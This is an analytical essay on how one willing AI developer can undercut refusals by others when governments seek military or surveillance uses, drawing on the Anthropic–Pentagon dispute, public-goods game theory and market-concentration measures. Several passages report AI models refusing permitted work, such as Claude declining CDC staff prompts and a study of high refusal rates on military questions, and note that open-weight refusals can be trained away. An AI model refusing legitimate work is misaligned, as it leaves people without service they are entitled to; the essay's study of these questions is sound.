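# Why one willing AI developer can defeat refusal by all the others

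## When a developer's refusal can restrain a government

When an AI developer refuses to let a government use its models for some purpose, the refusal stops the government only if every other accessible supplier with a good enough product also refuses. A developer's leverage therefore depends more on how many of its competitors are willing to allow the use than on how many exist.

Suppose an interior ministry wants a surveillance tool that reads millions of private messages and picks out people for the police to watch. Five developers have models the ministry could build it on. Four refuse, and the ministry buys from the fifth. If ten more developers entered the market and also refused, the ministry would still have its tool. It would lose the tool only if the fifth developer changed its mind.

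### What a developer sells, and how a government gets it

A frontier developer trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported defence uses of Claude, the US developer Anthropic's family of models. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. Most frontier developers keep this file private and sell access to the model.

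The developer sells a model that can read and write text, and can carry out multi-step tasks once a user connects it to databases and other software. The ministry turns this model into a surveillance tool by supplying the data and the purpose. A developer that refuses is therefore refusing a use of its product, not the product itself. The same ministry may hold a licence to translate documents with the same model, and the developer may have no way of telling the two jobs apart.

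A government can contract with a developer directly. In July 2025 four US companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million each. A government can also rent a model through a cloud company that already hosts government data. Microsoft (2025) announced that its Azure cloud had approval to run OpenAI's models at every US classification level. Azure had received the Secret and Top Secret approvals early that year.

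Governments get other models through an integrator, a contractor that builds other firms' models into systems a government uses. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Claude was running on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit of Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's partnership of late 2024 ran through Palantir and on Amazon's cloud, so each answer an analyst received depended on three companies.

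Finally, the government can run an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, on its own machines without anyone's continuing consent. In May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called open source "a new effort" for the department. The Pentagon had just cleared eight firms for classified work, including Reflection, which DW describes as a startup making open-source AI.

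### Getting onto a classified network

Putting a model on a classified network requires security approval as well as a contract. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data up to Secret. Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the approval procedure up to Secret, and its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) lays out the steps.

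Some part of the Pentagon must sponsor the service. An accredited outside assessor then tests it against the strictest set of controls that civilian agencies apply to cloud services, and against further military and classified-data requirements. DISA reviews the assessor's report and, if it finds the risk acceptable, grants a provisional authorization that covers only that service. The military customer must still accept the risk to its own data and issue an authority to operate. For Secret data, the supplier also has to run the service on infrastructure separate from its other business, and its staff have to pass security investigations. A software service that sits on an approved cloud inherits the cloud's compliance but still needs its own authorization.

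It is hard to say how long all this takes. The government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the Top Secret facility clearance that let it support classified projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, claims that its partners have cut preparation for classified compliance from over a year to a few months, but it is describing its own programme, and the figure doesn't include approval. In May 2026, Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported a forecast that additional models would come online "within the next few months".

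The wait mostly affects newcomers, though. A Google executive announced Secret-level authorization for a Google cloud product in May 2025, nine months before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic (Palmer, 2025), and Microsoft had received its own authorization even earlier. A government that has already admitted several suppliers can switch between them with much less delay. The Pentagon also controls the authorization process, since the sponsor, the agency that authorizes the service and the customer that accepts the risk all belong to it. DISA's rules let a Pentagon organisation fund the full assessment itself when only one supplier can meet a validated military need.

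### Four forms of refusal and who can lift them

A developer can refuse through its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. The developer can rewrite the policy alone, at any time, or relax it for one customer. In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial version and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

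A developer's policy binds a customer only once the customer has agreed to it as part of a contract. Both parties must then consent to lifting its limits, but a large buyer can make the developer's consent a condition of the next contract. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, did this in January 2026 when he ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. A state may also have the legal power to compel a developer. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain its services without the restrictions.

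Contract terms are also weak on classified systems because the developer cannot see whether the customer is keeping to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The monitoring software on the government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything.

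Withdrawal of service is a blunter measure. The supplier suspends access, ends the contract or declines to deliver the next version, and only the supplier can reverse the decision. Where the model comes through a cloud company or an integrator, that company may be the one that controls access. Wei and Shu, in a conceptual argument without experiments, add that the mere possibility of withdrawal shifts bargaining power once an institution has built its working routines around one family of models. How much a withdrawal accomplishes depends on where the model runs. A supplier that hosts the model on its own commercial servers can cut a customer off. According to undisputed evidence in the California case, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a copy of Claude already in place on the Pentagon's systems, and could only withhold newer models. A developer that has published a model's parameters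 can no longer withdraw that model.

The remaining form of refusal is built into the model itself. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and a model keeps that training wherever it runs, including on networks the developer cannot see. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. When a closed model refuses a request because of its training, the customer usually has to go back to the developer for a fix or a different model. Customers can also catch refusals early by testing, as the Pentagon and its cloud providers do before approving each new Claude model, but they will find a refusal only if they try a prompt that triggers it. With an open-weight model, anyone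 who has the parameters can try to train the refusals away.

A government can see contractual and trained refusals as the same risk. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied both on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that they also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. The California court, ruling a month earlier under a different statute, had stressed how little control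 the company keeps after delivery. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

### Refusal and denial

A refusal is one supplier's decision not to serve a government's intended use. Denial occurs when the government cannot carry out that use because no adequate supplier will serve it. A supplier is adequate if its product is good enough for the use, even if it is not the best. Four suppliers refused the invented ministry, but this did not amount to denial because another adequate supplier served it.

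A supplier holds a veto only if nobody else will do the work, but people easily mistake a refusal for a veto. Hegseth did so publicly in February 2026, when he accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Three days earlier he had told the company's representatives that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if the department wanted a different supplier. In its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an earlier ruling in the same suit, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also treated the choice of AI product as the Pentagon's to make.

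Even if a refusal doesn't stop the government from getting the AI it wants, the government may still have to wait some months, spend more money or accept lower quality.

### The argument in four premises

The claim about leverage rests on an argument with four premises.

1. Denial needs every adequate supplier to refuse.
2. At least one supplier is usually willing.
3. The willing supplier's product is good enough for the use.
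4. The government can reach that supplier in time and at a tolerable cost.

If all four hold, refusal by one developer, or even by most, will usually change who supplies the government without stopping the use.

The premise that denial requires every supplier to refuse is close to true by definition. Even if every supplier refused, a government might still compel one of them or build its own model. The other three premises are claims about the world, and together they imply that suppliers rarely all refuse.

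A willing supplier is one that will serve a particular use, for a particular customer, on terms the customer accepts. A developer that sells a ministry a translation service may still be unwilling to help it read private messages, so a list of companies with government contracts does not show how many would take on the contested job.

Whether the willing supplier is good enough also depends on the job. Finding unknown flaws in an adversary's software may require the best model available, while a much weaker one may be enough to sort messages by topic. Breaking Defense noted in May 2026 that the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, despite the administration's ban on the company. If the report is right, some officials did not think the alternatives were as good for that work.

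Reach covers accreditation, the labour of rebuilding systems around a different model, and the work that goes undone in the meantime. Governments can reduce all three in advance. In *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the release that named the eight cleared firms, the War Department promised to build an architecture that prevents "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single seller. Wei and Shu propose that military buyers go further and ask of every system whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. A government that can answer yes has removed most of the disruption a lone refusal could cause.

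The conclusion is about leverage, meaning a developer's power to decide whether a use happens, and leaves open whether the developer ought to refuse. According to Harris and Cho's summary, Anthropic held that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Both reasons could be sound even if a competitor took the work, and a refusal that stopped a government completely could still be a mistake.

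## Why denial requires every capable supplier to refuse

The premise that denial requires every capable supplier to refuse depends on how suppliers' decisions combine. Economists have studied the same pattern in public goods, which a whole group enjoys once they exist, whoever paid for them. In the standard theory, contributions add up, so if ten households each give a tonne of sand for a flood bank, the village has ten tonnes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways, and two of his rules fit developers who refuse a government.

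His example is a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everybody, so the island is only as safe as that dyke. Protection from flooding is therefore a weakest-link good, a shared outcome that depends only on the smallest contribution anyone makes. A best-shot good depends only on the largest single contribution. For example, if several batteries fire at a missile headed for a city, the city survives as long as one of them hits.

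In standard theory, people contribute too little to a public good because each can benefit from what the others contribute. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is much milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. In the weakest-link case, a landowner who builds a low dyke floods his own fields, however high his neighbours build theirs. Someone who holds back from a best-shot effort may lose nothing, since another person's effort may be enough. Hirshleifer used the weakest-link result to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

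His encouraging result doesn't carry over to the market for AI models, even though a joint refusal is a weakest-link good for the developers who want it. The result depends on no landowner on the island being paid for leaving a gap, whereas an AI developer can be paid for supplying what the others refuse.

### Denial and supply in one equation

Give every adequate and reachable supplier a number *s*, which is 1 if the supplier serves the use and 0 if it refuses. The government can go ahead if at least one of these numbers is 1, so supply is the largest of them, max(*s*). Each supplier's refusal is 1 − *s*. Denial occurs only if every refusal equals 1, so denial is the smallest of them, min(1 − *s*). The two are tied together:

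min(1 − *s*) = 1 − max(*s*)

Four developers refused the interior ministry and a fifth supplied it, so the values of *s* (1 for supplying, 0 for refusing) are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The ministry has its tool because the largest value is 1. If we instead count each refusal as 1, the values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Denial is the smallest of these, which is 0, because it requires all five developers to refuse.

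The government needs only one willing supplier, so supply is a best-shot good for it. Denial is a weakest-link good for the developers trying to bring it about. Under a weakest-link rule, as Hirshleifer put it, each individual has a veto on the total. Here the total is denial, so any supplier can block it by agreeing to supply the government. A supplier that refuses can prevent the government's use only if it is the only supplier.

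The equation covers suppliers that can replace one another. A classified system may also need a cloud company and an integrator, and neither can replace the model. The government then needs one willing supplier of each kind, so it can't get the system if all the firms of any one kind refuse. In the equation, supply becomes the maximum within each kind and the minimum across kinds. If five developers are willing but only one approved cloud company can host their models, that company can block the system by refusing.

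It also matters whether one supplier can do the whole job. If a use needs more computing capacity than any single firm can provide, the situation is more like the village's flood bank, where contributions add up and every refusal makes the total smaller. Refusals are less likely to limit uses such as sorting messages by topic, which need little capacity.

### The odds of a unanimous refusal

If each supplier independently refuses with probability 0.8, the probability that all n suppliers refuse is 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.51 for three suppliers, 0.33 for five and 0.11 for ten. With five suppliers, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one agrees, which is enough for the use to go ahead.

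To have a 90% chance that five firms all refuse, each must refuse with a probability of about 0.98 (the fifth root of 0.9), assuming they decide independently and are equally likely to refuse. With ten firms, each must refuse with a probability of about 0.99.

These figures treat all firms alike, but real firms differ. If four developers each refuse with probability 0.98 and a fifth refuses with probability 0.1, the average is still about 0.80, but the chance that all five refuse drops from 0.33 to 0.09. Anyone can run an open-weight model without asking, so an adequate one counts as a supplier with zero probability of refusing, which reduces the chance of denial to zero.

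The same arithmetic gives a rough measure of how much one developer's refusal matters. Denial is impossible if that developer agrees to supply, so refusing raises the chance of denial from zero to the chance that all the others refuse too. With four other suppliers, each with an independent 0.8 chance of refusing, that chance is 0.41. With nine it is 0.13, and if any other supplier is certain to agree, it is zero.

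Independence is a strong assumption, though. Developers hire from the same pool of engineers, are subject to the same laws and read the same news, so a scandal that turns one developer against a use may turn them all against it. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, the probability that they all refuse would be 0.8, whether there were three developers or ten. For a case in between, suppose that all developers follow one shared decision half the time and decide independently otherwise.

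| Number of firms | All refuse, independent decisions | All refuse, half shared | All refuse, perfectly correlated | Chance each firm needs for 90% joint refusal, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

When there are many firms, correlation between their decisions makes a joint refusal much more likely, but the chance that everyone refuses can never exceed the chance that the most willing firm refuses. If the fifth developer's chance of refusing is 0.1, the joint chance cannot rise above 0.1, however closely the other four agree. A common influence can also push the firms toward accepting. Hegseth's order of January 2026 put the same "any lawful use" demand into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which gave all the suppliers a reason to accept at the same time.

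Decisions can also be negatively related, meaning that one firm's refusal makes another less likely to refuse. If five firms take turns, with exactly one serving the customer each time, each firm refuses four times out of five, but they never all refuse at once. Firms don't need to coordinate for this to happen, because each competitor's refusal increases the share of the contract a firm can win.

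### Why each refusal makes serving more attractive

On the island, a landowner does best by matching the lowest of the other dykes, because building higher wastes money and building lower lets in the sea. If his neighbours all raise their dykes, he gains by raising his too.

Suppliers face the opposite incentive. Suppose the government offers a $200 million contract, split equally among whichever of five firms agree to serve. Serving costs each firm the equivalent of $60 million in lost customers, departing staff and troubled consciences. A firm that refuses neither earns revenue nor bears these costs. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

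| Firms already serving | What each of them earns after costs | What one more firm would earn by joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 140 |
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | −10 |
| 4 | −10 | −20 |
| 5 | −20 | – |

Three firms end up supplying the government. Each earns about $7 million and would earn nothing if it left. The other two stay out because a fourth supplier would lose $10 million. If one of the three withdraws on principle, one of the other two can profitably take its place, and the government again has three suppliers.

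Universal refusal is the least stable outcome in the table. If all five firms refuse, any one of them can earn $140 million by becoming the only supplier, more than a firm can make in any other position. Universal refusal would hold only if serving cost a firm more than the full $200 million, so that even a sole supplier lost money.

Raising the cost by less than that reduces the number of suppliers without stopping the use. Two firms would still supply the government at a cost of $70 million, and one would at $150 million. Campaigners who raised the cost from $60 million to $150 million would increase the number of refusals from two to four, but the government would still have a supplier.

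The example also shows why a count of refusals can mislead. Each of the five firms values its scruples at $60 million, yet two refuse and three serve the government. With ten such firms, seven would refuse, but the government's position would be the same because three would still serve it.

The government can also raise its offer, so a supplier that refuses $200 million may accept $300 million. A refusal therefore has to hold at the highest price the government is willing to pay for the use.

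So far, each firm has cared about its profits and its own part in the use. A developer might also care whether the use happens at all. Suppose each firm values stopping it at $150 million, and gets that benefit only if nobody serves. If every firm is refusing, one that starts serving gains $140 million in profit but loses the $150 million benefit, so each firm will keep refusing as long as it expects the others to. But the outcome with three suppliers is also stable. Once two other firms are serving, the third cannot stop the use by leaving, and would only give up its $7 million.

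Developers who care this much about the outcome are in a position more like the islanders'. They can reach a good outcome, but they will end up with a bad one if they doubt each other. Experimental economists have studied how often people in that position reach the good outcome.

### Experiments on weakest-link games

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory in the laboratory under the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules. Free riding means enjoying the good while others pay for it. The theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When subjects chose in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules.

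When players move in sequence under the weakest-link rule, a first mover who contributes knows that the next player gains by matching. Under the best-shot rule, the first mover can give nothing and leave the next player to contribute or go without. A developer that announces its refusal first might hope that competitors will match it, as they would under the weakest-link rule. Those that want denial more than they want the contract will, but the rest will see a chance to take a larger share of the money.

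Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported less encouraging experiments in 1990. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played repeated rounds without speaking. In each round, every student picked a whole number from 1 to 7, called effort, and the experimenters then announced the lowest number in the group. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own number.

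Each student earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and 70 cents if everybody chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Everyone earned the most when all of them chose 7, and nobody could then gain by choosing a lower number, but a student who doubted even one other member of the group had reason to do so.

In the large groups, choices started out widely scattered but fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached 1. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) reports that the lowest number in all seven large groups was 1 in every round after the third. Pairs of students who played together throughout did far better, with 12 of 14 pairs settling on 7.

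Weber also collected results from similar experiments with groups of other sizes. By the fifth round, 18% of the groups of three had a lowest number of 7, and 37% had a lowest number of 1. The lowest number was 1 in 80% of the groups of six and in every group of eight or more. Some of these samples are small (ten groups of six, seven groups of eight or nine), but larger groups clearly did worse. A market of five suppliers falls between groups of three, which sometimes succeeded, and groups of six, which almost always failed.

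In one variation, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil removed the cost of effort, so choosing 7 was free. In the first round 84% of the students chose 7, and by the fifth round 96% did. The experimenters then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1. Similarly, a developer that bans military work gives up little before any military has offered it a contract, so the ban is weak evidence of what the developer will do after an offer.

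Under a weakest-link rule, a group can still fail when each member has a 96% chance of choosing the top number. If 15 people choose independently, all of them choose it only 54% of the time.

The failures in these experiments came only from doubt about what the others would choose. A student who chose 1 while the others chose 7 earned 70 cents instead of $1.30, so no one gained by letting the group down. A developer that breaks a joint refusal gets the contract, so in this respect cooperation is harder in the market than it was in the laboratory.

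In other respects, the experiment made coordination harder than it is for developers. The students were strangers who could not talk and had only a few rounds to work out what the others would do, whereas developers publish their policies, make public statements and watch each other for years. Weber notes that communication helped small groups in one study, though large groups still struggled when they could talk. The experiments are good evidence that doubt about what others will do can make a joint effort fail, and that failure is more likely in larger groups. But we can't use them to estimate how often a handful of companies with lawyers, investors and a long shared history would fail.

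Developers also know less about one another than the students did. The students all had the same payoff table, but a developer can only guess how badly a competitor needs the revenue. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analysed a weakest-link good whose contributors each know only their own costs. They found several equilibria, and even the best was inefficient. A developer willing to accept its share of the lost revenue from a joint refusal may decide not to join because it suspects that another developer's share is too large for that developer to accept.

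Weber found a way to get large groups to cooperate. He started with two players and added others on a schedule everyone knew in advance, until 12 were playing. When newcomers could see the group's earlier results, several groups kept their lowest number above 1, and some reached 7. No group stayed above 1 if it started with 12 players or if its newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

Weber's newcomers learned from a record of high numbers that they could safely choose a high number themselves. A new AI developer that saw a record of joint refusal would also learn that a customer with a large budget has no supplier. Assurance contracts, under which each firm's pledge binds only if the others sign, can remove existing firms' doubts about one another, but a new developer could still sell to that customer.

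### Honest disagreement and the unilateralist's curse

A joint refusal can fail even when nobody is tempted by money. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, but any member can carry out a risky project alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it becomes public. The most optimistic member therefore determines the outcome, however cautious the others are.

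In the paper's model, a project has a true value, and each person estimates it with some random error and goes ahead if their estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1, so the project is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly approve the project about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person approves it is about 50% with four people and 58% with five. Nobody in the model is biased or selfish, but the more people who can act, the more likely it is that one of them will overestimate the project's value enough to approve it.

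The arithmetic is the same as for suppliers who each refuse with a fixed probability, but the unilateralist's curse may explain only some cases of a willing supplier. The curse is a theory about mistakes among people who share a goal. It could apply to a company that sells a surveillance tool because it sincerely misjudged how dangerous the tool would be. But a willing company may have made no mistake. It may think that helping its country's armed forces is a duty, or it may want the revenue.

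A firm that has the same goals as the others should take their refusals as a warning. Bostrom and colleagues model a case where the project is as likely to be good as bad. With two people, each should act only if their estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. They also suggest that groups pool their information or take a majority vote. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, goes further and argues that the curse affects only people who act naively on their own judgement, because a rational person would infer from everyone else's unwillingness that the others had all seen something bad.

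A firm with different goals has no such reason to hesitate. Its competitors' refusals show what they value, which it may already know and reject, and leave it a larger share of the contract. Sharing information will not persuade the firm to refuse, and it has no reason to accept a majority vote.

The curse also works in reverse, when one member can spoil something that needs everybody. In the Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the god Baldr can leave the underworld only if every object in the world weeps for him. All of them do except one giantess, so he stays. The refusing developers see the willing supplier as the giantess, while the government sees it as the one firm with the sense to act. The model doesn't determine who is right, because that depends on whether the use is good or bad. If the use is good, the developers who refuse are making the error, and the willing supplier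 corrects it.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on how people behave when they can force an outcome alone. The 1,518 participants included elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. Everyone who could impose a risky event had the same goal but different information about the event. On the whole, people acted too readily, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from an action that looked worthwhile. When only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, this reluctance reduced the tendency to act too readily.

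If companies feel the same reluctance, the last willing supplier may find the work more costly than it would if other firms were doing it too. In the example of the $200 million contract, serving might cost a firm $60 million when several firms do it, but $210 million when one firm does it alone and takes all the blame. No single firm would then break a universal refusal, since it would lose $10 million, but two firms that broke it together and split the contract would still make $40 million each. Lewis and colleagues studied people with a common goal, so we can only guess how far their finding applies to rival companies. But it suggests that a refusal is safest when everyone can see who broke it.

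### When a partial refusal still counts

The weakest-link rule is an extreme case. In 1993 the economist Richard Cornes described "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but the others still count. Their counterparts are "better-shot" goods, for which the largest contribution matters most. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat Hirshleifer's two rules as the limits of these broader families. Even the dykes may fall between the extremes. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler 2001) lists dyke building among its real examples of weaker-link and better-shot goods. A storm that breaches one low stretch may flood less land if the dykes on either side hold.

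Governments gain something from having several willing suppliers. They can make them compete on price, and can keep working if one goes bankrupt. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the benefit to the government comes from having at least one supplier, and the rest rises in proportion to the share of suppliers that are willing. With five firms, each of the first four refusals removes 4% of the full benefit, and the fifth removes the remaining 84%.

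When models differ in quality, a partial refusal can leave the government with a worse model even if it doesn't deny it one. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the government's task. If the developer of the best model refuses, the best score available to the government drops from 90 to 80. If the developer of the model that scores 60 refuses while better ones remain on offer, the government loses nothing. If the task needs a score of at least 55, refusal by the top four developers is enough for denial, because the fifth is willing but its model scores only 50.

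Short of denial, what the government loses depends mostly on how far the best remaining offer falls below the one it had before.

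## Counting willing suppliers instead of firms

A government cannot tell what offers remain after a refusal unless it knows which developers are willing. Few developers are willing or unwilling in every case. Their willingness depends on the use, the customer, the terms and the date, and may change when any of these changes.

Suppose a developer lets its own country's army use its model to plan fuel deliveries but not to pick targets, and refuses all work, even fuel planning, for a foreign army it distrusts. The developer is a willing supplier for the home army's logistics, but not for that army's targeting or for anything the foreign army wants.

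Anthropic's position in its talks with the Pentagon depended on all four conditions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, its policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one but still barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two bans. It was therefore willing to do most of the Pentagon's work, but only if those bans stayed in place.

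The customer also has to accept the terms. When the talks failed, the Pentagon banned Anthropic from all its work, including the intelligence analysis that the company's policy allowed, which left the Pentagon with one fewer supplier for that analysis. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that senior officials at the National Security Agency later argued for keeping access to Anthropic's Mythos model, because losing it would make it far harder for the agency to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems. If they were right, the several willing competitors could not adequately replace Mythos for that job.

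The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* names the eight firms that agreed to "lawful operational use" of their products on classified networks. But Oracle and Amazon's cloud business mainly host other companies' software, and Nvidia is best known for its chips, so a buyer that needed a language model could not treat the eight as interchangeable.

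### What the usual measure of concentration leaves out

Competition authorities usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000, and six score 1,667. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, which US agencies use to judge mergers, treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

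Squaring the shares gives large firms most of the weight. This suits an authority that wants to know whether a merger will weaken competition, since a large firm usually has more power over prices than a small one. But a government that needs only one supplier may not care how large that supplier is.

Suppose five equal firms all refuse to build the interior ministry's surveillance tool. The index is 2,000 and the ministry gets nothing. Now suppose the market has only two firms, with shares of 90% and 10%. The index is 90² + 10², or 8,200. The large firm refuses and the small one agrees. The small firm contributes only 100 of the 8,200 points, but it can supply the whole tool if its model is good enough and it has the computing capacity to run it.

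The same problem arises with mergers. The agencies calculate the rise in the index as twice the product of the two firms' shares, so a merger between firms with 20% and 5% adds 200 points, a significant increase under the guideline. Suppose the smaller firm was the ministry's only willing supplier. The index rises by 200 points whether the merged company adopts the larger firm's refusal, and the ministry loses its tool, or adopts the smaller firm's policy, and the ministry gains a bigger supplier.

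An economist might reply that we have defined the market too broadly, and that the index should cover only sales for the contested use, so that firms that refuse have no share. The index would then be 10,000, the highest possible score, if there were one willing supplier, and the use would go ahead. If every firm refused, there would be no sales from which to calculate an index. The narrower index does help in estimating how much the government will have to pay, because a sole willing supplier can charge far more than one of five.

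### The case for counting firms

Still, counting firms is useful, mainly because outsiders often don't know which ones are willing. Having fewer firms reduces the chance of finding a willing one.

A small group also finds it easier to act together. The U.S. Department of Justice warns that a merger in a concentrated market may increase coordination among the remaining competitors. Its concern is competition, but firms that watch each other closely enough to keep prices up could also check that the others are still refusing. Small groups did better in the weakest-link experiments.

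With few firms, the next-best model may also be far behind the best. Unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that the main competitors could need months to come close to Claude for warfare. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Breaking Defense (2026) that workflows on the other models were "very similar" and that he expected little disruption. He had an obvious interest, though, in playing down the department's dependence on a company it had just banned.

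If there is only one supplier, its refusal leaves the government without the technology unless the government can compel it to supply or find another source. The Pentagon came close to this position on its classified networks, where Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be operating until early 2026, according to Scientific American. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael recalled the Pentagon's alarm at being "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

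Hegseth's claim that the Pentagon had many other vendors could also have been right, since three of Anthropic's competitors held Pentagon contracts. Michael's worry makes sense if he was thinking of the models already available to the Pentagon for classified work. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, estimated in March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Counting firms would not have shown how exposed the Pentagon was in the meantime.

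### Where the two counts give different answers

The table compares the two measures for a single contested use. It assumes that every willing supplier is adequate and reachable and has enough capacity.

| Market | Concentration index | Willing suppliers | Does the use go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, which refuses | 10,000 | 0 | No |
| One firm, which agrees | 10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| Two firms (90% and 10%), only the small one agrees | 8,200 | 1 | Yes |
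| Five equal firms, all refuse | 2,000 | 0 | No |
| Five equal firms, one agrees | 2,000 | 1 | Yes |

Someone who counts firms will expect refusals to have more effect in a concentrated market and less as new firms enter, while someone who counts willing suppliers will expect a new firm to matter only if it is willing. The predictions agree when a willing firm enters a market where all the others refuse. They differ when the new firm also refuses, because the market is then less concentrated but the government is no better off. They also differ when the last willing supplier starts refusing, since the use stops although the number of firms has not changed.

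The number of firms is most useful for forecasting, before the firms have taken positions. Once we know which suppliers are willing, adequate and reachable, we don't need the count to know whether the use can go ahead today. The count may still help us guess about next year, because each firm that now refuses could later agree.

The number of willing suppliers is also the number of firms that would have to change their minds before a government was denied AI. If three firms are willing, all three would have to refuse.

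### Suppliers that are hard to classify

A developer's policy may permit a use that its model declines. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested public models on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote to be realistic, common and likely to be refused. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2% of them, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet refused 33.5% and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, refused 25.8%. OpenAI's model refused nearly three times as often as Anthropic's, even though OpenAI had reached a new agreement with the Pentagon and Anthropic had not.

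These rates are weak evidence about military work in general. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models, and they chose questions likely to cause refusals. They also tested the public versions of the models, which may behave differently from versions for government customers. By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on questions about military doctrine, and the highest refusal rate it lists is 1.7%. However, the few refusals tended to come on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they should handle detainees, so a model that rarely refuses could still be useless for a task that depends on those questions.

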